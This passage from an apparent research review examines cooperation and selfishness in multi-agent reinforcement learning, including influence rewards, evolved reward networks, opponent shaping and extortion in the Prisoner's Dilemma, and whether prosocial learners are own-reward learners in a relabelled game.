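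In a Cleanup recording, the one agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going to an apple, so its rivals could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside their view. The agent gained influence by giving them this useful information.

Jaques and colleagues explain why influence might tend to be helpful, at least when it works through messages. The listener learns its actions only from its extrinsic reward, so it learns to respond to a message only if doing so earns it more. Consistent with this, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the choice of messages on influence alone, with no weight on extrinsic reward. But the agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled its listeners would have lost influence over time, a deterrent that would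 be absent in a single encounter.

The explanation is weaker for physical actions. An agent that runs away from a beam is also acting in its own interest, but only because of the threat. In the best basic setting for Cleanup, the influenced agents also received some reward for being influenced, so they had a reason to respond even to useless signals.

A simpler test shows that helping can be a side effect of the influence reward. One agent is locked in a box, and another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents trained only on their own reward never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because a freed agent behaves very differently from a trapped one. An agent could also earn the influence reward by locking another agent in, although it would then have fewer chances to influence that agent.

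Related rewards also have mixed effects. Shah and colleagues studied empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. When two mechanically linked agents each maximized their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong; otherwise, one dominated the other. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), agents earned reward for influencing each other and for being influenced. An agent helped its partner with a task whose reward went only to the partner, but only when it had this intrinsic reward. The partner could in effect reward the help by being responsive.

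Later tests of the influence reward were less encouraging. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it hardly raised the collective return in Coins or in a small version of Cleanup. This version of Cleanup has no beams, so agents must walk to each piece of waste, which makes cooperation harder. A master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined influence and curiosity rewards in agents trained with PPO and found no conclusive effect, but it did not tune the settings. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on the learning algorithm and the details of the game.

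### Letting evolution choose the reward

Hughes and colleagues found good weights for inequity aversion by trying many values. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let the intrinsic reward evolve instead. Each of their agents has a policy network that chooses actions and a small reward network that computes the intrinsic reward. The reward network receives a fading sum of each player's recent extrinsic rewards and produces

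u = v₁ max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

where f is the list of five sums, with the agent's own first. The weights w₁ and w₂ contain five numbers each, so evolution has 14 numbers to adjust.

The system works on two time scales. On the fast one, each agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning from its extrinsic reward plus u, while the reward network stays fixed. On the slow one, evolution copies the more successful reward networks and makes small random changes to their weights. Success is measured as apples collected minus fines, averaged over many episodes. It excludes the intrinsic reward, so a reward network can't spread just by giving its agent large rewards. It spreads if the behaviour it encourages raises this score, including through effects too delayed for the agent to learn from directly.

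The result depends on which agents play together and who gets credit for a group's success. Suppose half the reward networks in a large population make their agents contribute to a public good, and the other half make their agents free-ride. Contributing costs an agent 1 and gives each of its four partners 0.75. If groups form at random, an agent has two contributing partners on average and receives 1.5 from them, and a contributor then pays 1. The table compares the average success of the two kinds of network under three arrangements:

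| Arrangement | Contributing network | Free-riding network |
|---|---|---|
| Own network, random groups | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Own network, similar agents grouped together | 2 | 0 |
| One network for the whole group, credited with the group's total | 10 | 0 |

When groups are formed at random, free-riders always benefit from contributors and outdo them, so reward networks that encourage contributing die out. If contributors play only with each other, they do better than free-riders. If everyone in a group shares a reward network, no agent can exploit a partner with a more generous one, and the networks that spread are those that help the group.

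Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode. Without reward networks, the groups earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When groups were random, giving each agent its own evolving reward network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Grouping similar agents led to high returns, but only if the agents had reward networks. Shared reward networks did about as well with random groups, matching the returns from the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

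Grouping similar agents requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each one is. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues counted how often an agent cleaned in the previous episode. In Harvest, they rated an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group average, so an agent that was simply bad at finding apples would rank highly. Shared networks don't need such a measure, but only because the researchers give everyone in a group the same reward. Wang and colleagues compare this to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of the groups that hold it. Policies still compete on their own returns, so selection still favours free-riders even while the shared reward trains the policies to cooperate.

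Evolution also arrived at different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two terms nearly vanished, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs, and the researchers suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep the others from overharvesting. For example, if x is a weighted sum of everyone's recent rewards, max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 10, 0) rises until x reaches 10 and then falls, so agents gain from modest harvests and lose from heavy ones.

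These networks had exact knowledge of every agent's rewards, which Wang and colleagues say is unrealistic. A version that used predicted future rewards could help only once its predictions were good, and it was less stable and generally did worse. Their title calls the evolved behaviour "altruistic", a word biologists define by costs and benefits to fitness, regardless of motive.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

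Each agent in the work of Mohamed and colleagues estimates the others' rewards with its own predictor, but it still needs their observations and actions during training. It also stores its own rewarded moments and trains on them, because an agent that only cleaned would otherwise forget how much reward an apple gives.

The algorithm can use the estimates in two ways. In the reward version, they replace the true rewards in a social term, such as inequity aversion, that the algorithm adds to the agent's reward. In the policy-update version, the reward stays the same, and the estimates change how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action.

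PPO scores each action by how much better things went than the agent expected. The policy-update version computes a similar score for each of the other agents, using the learner's own predictions of rewards and future prospects. For a benevolent preference, which simply values the others' gains, the strength of reinforcement is

own score + α × average of the others' scores

Mohamed and colleagues chose α = 3 for five-player Escape Room. Suppose an agent pulls the lever and scores −0.5, while the others average +0.8. The total is −0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.9, so the agent becomes more likely to pull the lever again, even though pulling it lowered its own reward.

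This makes the policy-update version hard to classify. Other agents' estimated gains affect every update to the agent's policy, but its reward function contains only its own extrinsic reward, so someone who checked only that function would take it for an own-reward learner. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the policy updates don't maximize any fixed objective.

The next table compares four kinds of learner. "Total" is the collective return, and "poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least. Inequity aversion here includes the estimate of each agent's prospects.

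| Learner | Escape Room: total (poorest) | Cleanup: total (poorest) | Harvest: total (poorest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Benevolent, estimates in policy update | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward | 17 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

In Escape Room and Cleanup, agents that used estimated rewards cooperated nearly as well as agents that saw the true ones. In Harvest they did less well, partly because the large fines dominated what the predictor learned. Benevolent agents with estimates still left apples for longer than own-reward learners did, eating them at step 195 on average rather than step 46.

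Inequity aversion worked only as part of the reward, which it lowers when the agent is ahead. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others', which gave the agent too little reason to stop. The benevolent preference was generally safer in the policy update, where it also kept up production in Cleanup when agents saw only part of the map. But this version weakens in large groups, because one agent's action has less effect on the average score of many others, and it failed completely with twelve agents in Escape Room.

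### Who pays?

If the cleaning in Cleanup were shared equally, the two poorest agents would do 40% of it. Among the benevolent agents with true rewards, the two poorest did 96%. When the policy update used estimates instead, the two poorest still did 89%, though they earned more. Among the inequity-averse agents, the two poorest did 51%.

In every successful Escape Room group, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes, and reduced the rewards of agents whose returns had been higher than others'. If two agents average 10 and three average −1, the mildest setting of their formula cuts a reward of 10 for either of the first two to about 6.2. The strongest setting they report cuts it to about −5.3.

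With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and even the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode on average. The total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three of them would pull it 18% of the time, which matches the rate Mohamed and colleagues observed.

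### Agents with different rewards

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own will misjudge them if their rewards differ. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents that used estimates still shared more evenly than agents with the same preference that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards.

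No group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when every agent could see the true rewards. So the misjudgement did no harm here, but only because none of the agents acted on how much others valued apples. Mohamed and colleagues say the test can't show whether such estimates would mislead agents that did. They also note that the method can't handle agents rewarded for different events. If apples harmed one agent, for instance, a benevolent partner that liked apples would count each apple that agent ate as a gain, and might learn to feed it more.

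### Does referring to others' payoffs help them?

Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction was 0.85 in both games, so each agent counted another's apple almost as much as its own. The collective return rose, but in every Cleanup group that earned more than 20 in total, at least one agent failed to earn a positive return. Similarly, when Kong and colleagues trained four Cleanup agents on the group's total reward, two of the agents earned all of it.

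| Design | Does the added term refer to others' payoffs? | Do agents need access to them? | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | No, only to their actions | No | Higher total in the original tests, little effect in later ones |
| Evolved reward, own network, random groups | It can | Yes | No gain in Cleanup, some in Harvest |
| Evolved reward, shared network | Yes, in the form that evolved | Yes | Higher total in both games |
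| Estimated from own rewards | Yes, as the agent would value them | No | Higher total, though sometimes less for the poorest |
| Own reward plus 0.85 of others' | Yes | Yes | Higher total, with nothing for some agents in Cleanup |

A higher total return doesn't by itself show that the other agents are better off, because the total includes the agent's own return and most of it can go to one agent. In Harvest, benevolent agents that estimated the others' rewards earned almost twice as much in total as own-reward learners, but the poorest agent's return fell from 28 to 9. When benevolent agents used the others' true rewards, one agent earned about 560 of the total of 657. Mohamed and colleagues ran a control that only scaled up each agent's own reward, without using information about the others. Its agents earned 302 in total, and the poorest earned 31, more than the poorest agent earned with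 any social preference.

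## Do learners paid only their own reward always act selfishly?

Learners trained only on their own reward don't always act selfishly. They fight in some games and cooperate in others, and the difference can come from the game, the size of the neural network or the partners they trained with. Acting selfishly doesn't reliably benefit the agent either. In some experiments, these learners became better at taking rewards for themselves but ended up with less.

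### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of learners in two games, with each learner maximizing only its own reward. In Gathering, a player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

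The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. Agents became most aggressive when apples were scarce and tagged players stayed out for a long time. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a player can collect at most one apple every five steps, and one apple grows every five steps. Two players who share the apples each get one every ten steps, so removing the other player for 25 steps gains the tagger 2.5 extra apples. If two apples grow every five steps, both players already collect as fast as they can, and tagging gains nothing.

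In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within that distance, on the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share the reward from further away. Some pairs met first and then hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

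Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners and kept the reward rule the same:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of future rewards | More tagging | More lone hunting |
| More stored experience | Less tagging | Less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | More tagging | Less lone hunting |

Patient agents probably tagged more because aiming takes time and the extra apples come only later. In the example above, the 2.5 extra apples are worth about 2.2 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.8 at 0.9. Leibo and colleagues also compared agents that stored 100,000 steps of experience with agents that stored 1,000,000. They suggest that a larger memory helps agents learn to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

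Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks can learn more difficult policies. In Gathering, defection is harder because an agent has to aim at a moving target to tag a rival, but it can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a pack hunter has to keep track of its partner as well as the prey, while a lone hunter only has to follow the prey.

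This explanation, which rests on what each policy requires, seems plausible. If it is right, the training reward and a payoff table are not enough to predict how agents behave, since both games have versions whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A wolf may then hunt alone because it never learned to hunt with a partner, even where doing so would have earned it more.

### Better harvesters, smaller harvests

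In the original version of Harvest, Perolat and colleagues found that own-reward learners went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, they wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. In the second, the agents learned to head for the densest patches. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. In a recording from this phase, no apples could grow after about step 500.

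Each agent had become better at harvesting, but the average agent was worse off. The algorithm could learn restraint, since a single agent with the same kind of reward, alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably. In the earlier example of the last apple in a patch, a lone agent would bear the whole loss of four later apples instead of a fifth of it.

The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to tag each other out of the game, which left fewer agents eating at any one time, rather than because they learned to hold back. The total eventually rose slightly above its original level. With tagging disabled, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

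In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested the apples inside sustainably. The others mostly stripped the rest of the map and earned less. On maps with walls, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

If the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

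With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 3 every round. One who always defects gets 4 once and 1 from then on, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 4 and 0 in turn. If the discount factor is above 1/3, cooperating gives the highest discounted return, so an own-reward learner facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating. But always defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects, and two independent learners usually end up both defecting.

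Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a way out, known as LOLA. Let V¹ and V² be the two players' expected returns, and θ¹ and θ² the parameters of their policies. An ordinary independent learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner adjusts θ¹ to raise

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇V²

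The gradient ∇V² is taken with respect to θ², so Δθ² is the step, scaled by η, that the other player would take to improve its own return. A LOLA learner therefore accounts for how its current behaviour will change what its partner learns, and it has less reason to defect if defecting would teach the partner to defect.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, and each received about −2 per round under the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used. Pairs of LOLA learners settled on tit-for-tat and cooperated. The LOLA formula uses the other player's return, V², only to predict how that player will learn, and the agent still tries to increase its own return.

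The basic version of LOLA needs access to the other player's parameters, although Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from observed actions. A later paper, *COLA* (2022), criticizes LOLA as inconsistent because each agent models its partner as a naive learner even when both use LOLA.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why awareness of a partner's learning leads to cooperation. Its learning-aware agents maximize their own return over a series of games, while a naive partner updates its policy between games. The agents can remember earlier games, so they can learn how their play changes their partner's.

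Against a naive learner, the agents learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. An extorting player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, and keeps most of the gain. Here is an example for the Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections:

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
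|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| The extorter defected and its partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| The extorter cooperated and its partner defected | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always defects against the extorter soon ends up in mutual defection, where each player gets 1 a round. If the partner always cooperates instead, it averages about 2.14 a round and the extorter about 3.29. For every point the partner earns above 1, the extorter earns two above 1. The partner earns the most by always cooperating, so a naive learner that maximizes only its own return moves toward cooperation.

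If two extorters meet and neither changes its strategy, they eventually both defect, and they keep defecting because neither cooperates after mutual defection. But each can raise its own return by cooperating more, because an extorter's strategy gives its partner a higher return for cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents that had learned extortion against naive learners became cooperative when trained against each other.

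A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none had seen how its behaviour could change a learner. Mixed groups, which also included naive learners, learned to cooperate. Playing against naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to move from defection to extortion, and playing against each other gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. The same analysis may explain LOLA's success. LOLA learners that looked only a few learning steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned little.

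Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents in a two-player version of Cleanup. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but these partners still earned more than they did with agents trained using the competing methods. When two learning-aware agents played together, they divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less.

### Ordinary learners with varied partners

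All this machinery may not be necessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), independent learners cooperated after training on only their own reward with a standard actor-critic algorithm. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and could remember the game so far. Their partner was another learner in half of the games and a randomly chosen fixed strategy in the other half, and they weren't told which.

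These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting in two control experiments. In one, they trained only with other learners. In the other, they received information about their partner at the start of each game.

Weis and colleagues explain this through the same sequence of extortion and cooperation. An agent that has to work out who it is playing learns to adapt during the game, and a partner can steer an agent that adapts. They checked the steps separately with a second learning algorithm:

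1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and adjust to it within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative.

This is probably the clearest evidence that agents trained only on their own reward don't always act selfishly. The main experiment and the controls used the same reward, game and algorithm, and differed only in the partners or what the agents knew about them. But the game was a simple one with two actions, and it's not yet clear how well the method works in games like Cleanup.

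### Partners that exploit, reciprocate or punish

An own-reward learner can also cooperate at its own expense. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for a learning rule instead of designing one by hand. They tested the rule in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. After 50 matches against an agent using the rule, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%.

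At those rates, the naive learner earns about 0.6 a round, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. It learned only from its own return, and small improvements at each stage led it to a policy that mainly benefited its partner. Lee and colleagues also replayed the matches with the other agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the way the other agent's policy changed over time had led it to cooperate.

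Two agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. This is weaker evidence about own-reward learning, because when the rule was trained against a copy of itself, it was scored on the average of both agents' returns.

Other partners make cooperation pay by reciprocating. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained agents they call Reciprocators. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner's actions have raised or lowered its expected return, minus its own effect on the partner's. At each step it gets an intrinsic reward:

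balance × effect of its current action on the partner's expected return

The Reciprocator earns an extra reward of 1 for raising its partner's expected return by 0.5 when the balance is +2, or for lowering it by 0.5 when the balance is −2.

A naive learner averaged −1.06 against a Reciprocator and −1.98 against another naive learner. Mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2. Despite the paper's title, the Reciprocator is not an own-reward learner, because its training reward has an added term. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both players such a term could be said to turn the dilemma into a cooperative game, but they reply that the term rewards reciprocity, which need not mean cooperation. The naive learner, however, cooperated with the Reciprocator without any added term in its own reward.

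*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly how much depends on the partner. Its agent observes only its own reward, but it values an action partly by what the result would be worth to it in the other player's place. If it weights both places equally, cooperating with a cooperator in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Like the policy-update method of Mohamed and colleagues, this is a borderline case, because the agent receives only its own reward but maximizes a value that includes an estimate of the other player's.

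Morri and colleagues paired their agent with an ordinary PPO learner trained only on its own reward. When the agent always followed its cooperative policy, the PPO learner exploited it, earning 3.7 a round while the agent earned 0.7. In another version, the agent switched to a hostile policy for a while whenever the PPO learner's actions had reduced the agent's reward too much. The PPO learner cooperated with this version, and together they earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. Two PPO learners paired with each other had earned a total of 2.

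Switching was less useful in the two-player version of Cleanup, where the always-cooperative agent and its PPO partner did slightly better. The main difficulty there was dividing the work, which threatening a partner does little to solve.

Fines can also make cooperating more rewarding. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, studied a public goods game in which each of five players can contribute 1. The game triples the contributions and divides them equally, so a player who contributes gets back 0.6 of their own contribution and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing earns more. In experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation for every amount they tried deducting from the punisher, while a fine of 0.2 did so only when that deduction was fairly small.

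Tang and colleagues gave their agents a procedure for deciding when to punish. It estimates how harmful an action is and punishes less often if earlier fines have had no effect. Ordinary own-reward learners could also punish but had to learn when to do so, and they mostly failed to cooperate.

Language models trained in social dilemmas show a similar pattern. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary independent training led the models to defect in every environment tested. As a remedy, it explores Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). This method makes mutually beneficial actions more likely when the interaction has gone well so far. But *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of the method's success to a strong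 initial bias towards cooperation, so incentives may not explain all of the resulting cooperation.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent led a naive learner to mutual cooperation in a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. The modification changed the first agent's payoffs so that it earned most when both cooperated. The naive learner cooperated even though its own payoffs had stayed the same.

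### Is it still selfish if it pays?

All of this cooperation is arguably still selfish, because the agents cooperate only when it raises their own return. Foerster and colleagues write that LOLA agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest". Learning-aware agents that cooperate with each other also extort naive learners, and the PPO learner that cooperated with a partner able to retaliate exploited a partner that always cooperated. By contrast, an agent that gives enough weight to its partner's reward cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when its partner defects.

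But in the reply, "selfish" describes the reward the agent trains on, whereas the original claim was about how the agent acts. If cooperation and defection both count as selfish whenever they increase the learner's own reward, we can't predict which one a learner will choose just from knowing it is selfish. We also need to know the game, the partners and what the learner is able to learn.

The reply also relies on own-reward learners choosing whatever gives them the most reward, and they sometimes don't. The naive learner in Lee and colleagues' experiment would have received more reward by always defecting. The agents that ate red mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms failed to learn a policy that was better for both them and the group. Training pushes a policy towards a higher return, but it can stop at a poor policy, and other agents' learning can make a good policy worse.

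What an agent trains on, how it acts and who gains are therefore separate matters. The last column of this table counts gains and losses in extrinsic reward, compared with random play for the Harvest agents and with mutual defection for the others:

| Agent | Trained on | Conduct | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest agents at their low point | Own reward | Ate apples as fast as they could | The average agent lost |
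| Learners trained with varied partners | Own reward | Cooperated | Both gained |
| Naive learner facing the discovered rule | Own reward | Mostly cooperated | It lost and its partner gained |
| Reciprocator facing a naive learner | Own reward plus a term for reciprocating | Mostly cooperated | Both gained |

The first three agents all trained only on their own reward, but someone watching them play would probably call only the Harvest agents selfish. The Harvest agents' behavior left the average agent worse off.

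## Is a prosocial learner just a "selfish" learner with a different reward?

At the level of the learning algorithm, most prosocial learners are own-reward learners in a different game. The designer could write the social term into the game's payoffs instead of adding it to an agent's reward, and training would run identically. The distinction matters when someone changes the game or asks how many apples each agent collected.

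### The relabelling argument

The argument has four steps:

1. At each step of the game, the learning algorithm receives an observation and one number.
2. In a game G, a prosocial learner's number is its own extrinsic reward plus a social term.
3. Now define a second game, G′, with the same states and actions, in which the game itself pays out that total. An own-reward learner in G′ receives the same number after the same events.
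4. If both learners also get the same observations, run the same algorithm and make the same random choices, they make the same updates and end up with the same policy.

"Prosocial in G" and "selfish in G′" then describe a single process.

The published formulas fit this argument. McKee and colleagues define an agent's objective as the discounted sum of a utility, and note that in standard reinforcement learning this utility is the extrinsic reward. Hughes and colleagues replace the extrinsic reward in the actor-critic update with a "subjective reward". Neither method needs a special algorithm for social rewards.

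For a worked example, let G be the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, and give a learner equal weights of 0.5 on its own reward and its partner's. If both players use these weights, G′ has the following payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the learner uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. Each game lasts one round, so there is no next state, and the estimate for the chosen action moves a tenth of the way towards the number the learner receives. Both estimates start at 1. The next table follows a prosocial learner and an own-reward learner through the same three rounds of G, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

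| Learner's and partner's choices | Payoffs in G | Prosocial learner's number | Its estimates for C and D | Own-reward learner's number | Its estimates for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 0, 4 | 2 | 1.10, 1.00 | 0 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| D, C | 4, 0 | 2 | 1.10, 1.10 | 4 | 0.90, 1.30 |
| C, C | 3, 3 | 3 | 1.29, 1.10 | 3 | 1.11, 1.30 |

After three rounds, the prosocial learner has the higher estimate for cooperating, and the own-reward learner has the higher estimate for defecting. An own-reward learner in G′ would receive rewards of 2, 2 and 3, so its estimates would match the prosocial learner's in every row.

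The argument doesn't cover every design. A game's rewards can depend only on states and actions, so the social term must too. The penalties for inequity also depend on past rewards, but G′ can include the running sums of those rewards in its state. The influence reward, however, depends on the probabilities in the other agents' current policies. Those policies change as the agents learn, so no fixed set of payoffs could reproduce the reward. The policy-update method of Mohamed and colleagues leaves the reward as it is and changes how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action, so there is no social reward to move into the game.

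The first step also assumes that a single number can express everything the designer wants the agent to pursue. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reviews the conditions under which this is true, one of which is that the designer can rank every pair of outcomes. A designer who sees no way to compare one agent's gain with another's can't write the reward for either game.

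### When everyone has the same reward

In the table for G′, both players get the same number in every cell. McKee and colleagues call such games "pure-common interest" and give the card game Hanabi as an example. Researchers don't normally call a learner trained on Hanabi selfish, even though it maximizes the number it receives, just as an own-reward learner does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A paper that starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma and adds reward sharing would call the two agents prosocial, while one that starts from G′ would call them teammates. Papers normally use "selfish" only when the payoffs conflict, so in practice the word describes a learner together with a game. If maximizing its own training reward were enough to make a learner selfish, the word would apply to every reinforcement learner, including one trained only on other agents' rewards, and so would not distinguish one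 learner from another.

### Where the agent ends

The choice between G and G′ is also a choice about where to draw the line between agent and environment. By convention in reinforcement learning, anything the agent can't change at will is part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of the reward, even if that runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. Under this convention, the code that mixes in other agents' rewards is part of the environment, so the learner faces G′.

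Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead place the source of reward inside the organism. The usual diagram shows reward arriving from the outside world. Following the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, they call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone comparing reinforcement learning with animals, whose reward signals arise in their own brains. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that generates the reward. The "organism" is the learner together with this internal part.

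If we draw the agent's boundary around the organism, the social term is part of the agent and the game is still G. Interdependence theory makes a similar distinction between the given payoffs of a game and the effective payoffs a person acts on. If we draw the boundary around the learner alone, the social term is part of the environment. Abel and colleagues note that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, and they list the boundary between the two among its open questions. The mathematics of reinforcement learning therefore gives no reason to prefer either description.

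### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a designer should reward an agent for exactly what the designer wants. Their simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the designer's measure of success, rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't raise its fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty.

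The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness each produced. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and a positive reward when it wasn't hungry. Every function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Rewards that favored not being thirsty too strongly did badly because the agent ate too little.

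In a second environment, food was in closed boxes. In one version, it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, and the best reward for that version also favoured opening boxes. The agent learned to open them while they were still empty, so it was ready when the food arrived. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, concludes more generally that the designer's goals and the agent's need not match when the agent has limited computing power.

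The same gap exists with social rewards. Someone who wants a high collective return may get it by penalizing each agent for being ahead. Someone who cares only about one agent's score may do best to make that agent prosocial, as in the Stag Hunt. The terms in a training reward therefore don't show whom the designer wants to benefit. (Whether the trained agent itself wants its reward is a separate question.)

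### Fish, money and apples

One reply to the relabelling argument is that the payoffs in G may measure something outside the training code. Suppose each learner steers a fishing boat, and each crew sells what its own boat catches. By cooperating, a boat gives up 1 ton of fish so that the other boat catches 3 tons more. If the training reward gives each boat's catch a weight of 0.5, the cooperating learner's reward rises by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The designer can call this reward the learner's own payoff in G′, but the boat's crew still has 1 ton less to sell.

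I can't rebut this reply when the payoffs are fish or money. In those cases, "prosocial" gives information that "selfish in G′" leaves out.

The apples in Cleanup are different, because nobody eats or sells them. If they don't represent anything outside the game, treating G as the real game is only a convention. It is still useful, because researchers can compare learners by measuring all their results in the payoffs of G.

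The answer is different when agents actually transfer rewards, as under a reward-exchange contract. If each crew gives half of its revenue to the other, G′ correctly lists what each crew earns, and a learner that maximizes its crew's income is an own-reward learner in the ordinary sense.

### Does a prosocial learner need to know more?

Another reply is that prosocial learners, such as inequity-averse ones, need information about other agents' rewards, while own-reward learners don't. Someone has to measure those rewards and send them to the learner's training code, which may be impossible if the agents have different owners.

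A prosocial learner in G needs information about other agents' rewards that an own-reward learner in G does not. An own-reward learner in G′ depends on the same information, because G′ uses it to calculate the learner's reward. Suppose a learner with equal weights receives 0.5 because its partner has eaten an apple out of view. The learner cannot see what caused the reward, and neither could an own-reward learner in G′. Some social terms also need less information than others, since agents can estimate each other's rewards from their own experience.

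### Changing the game

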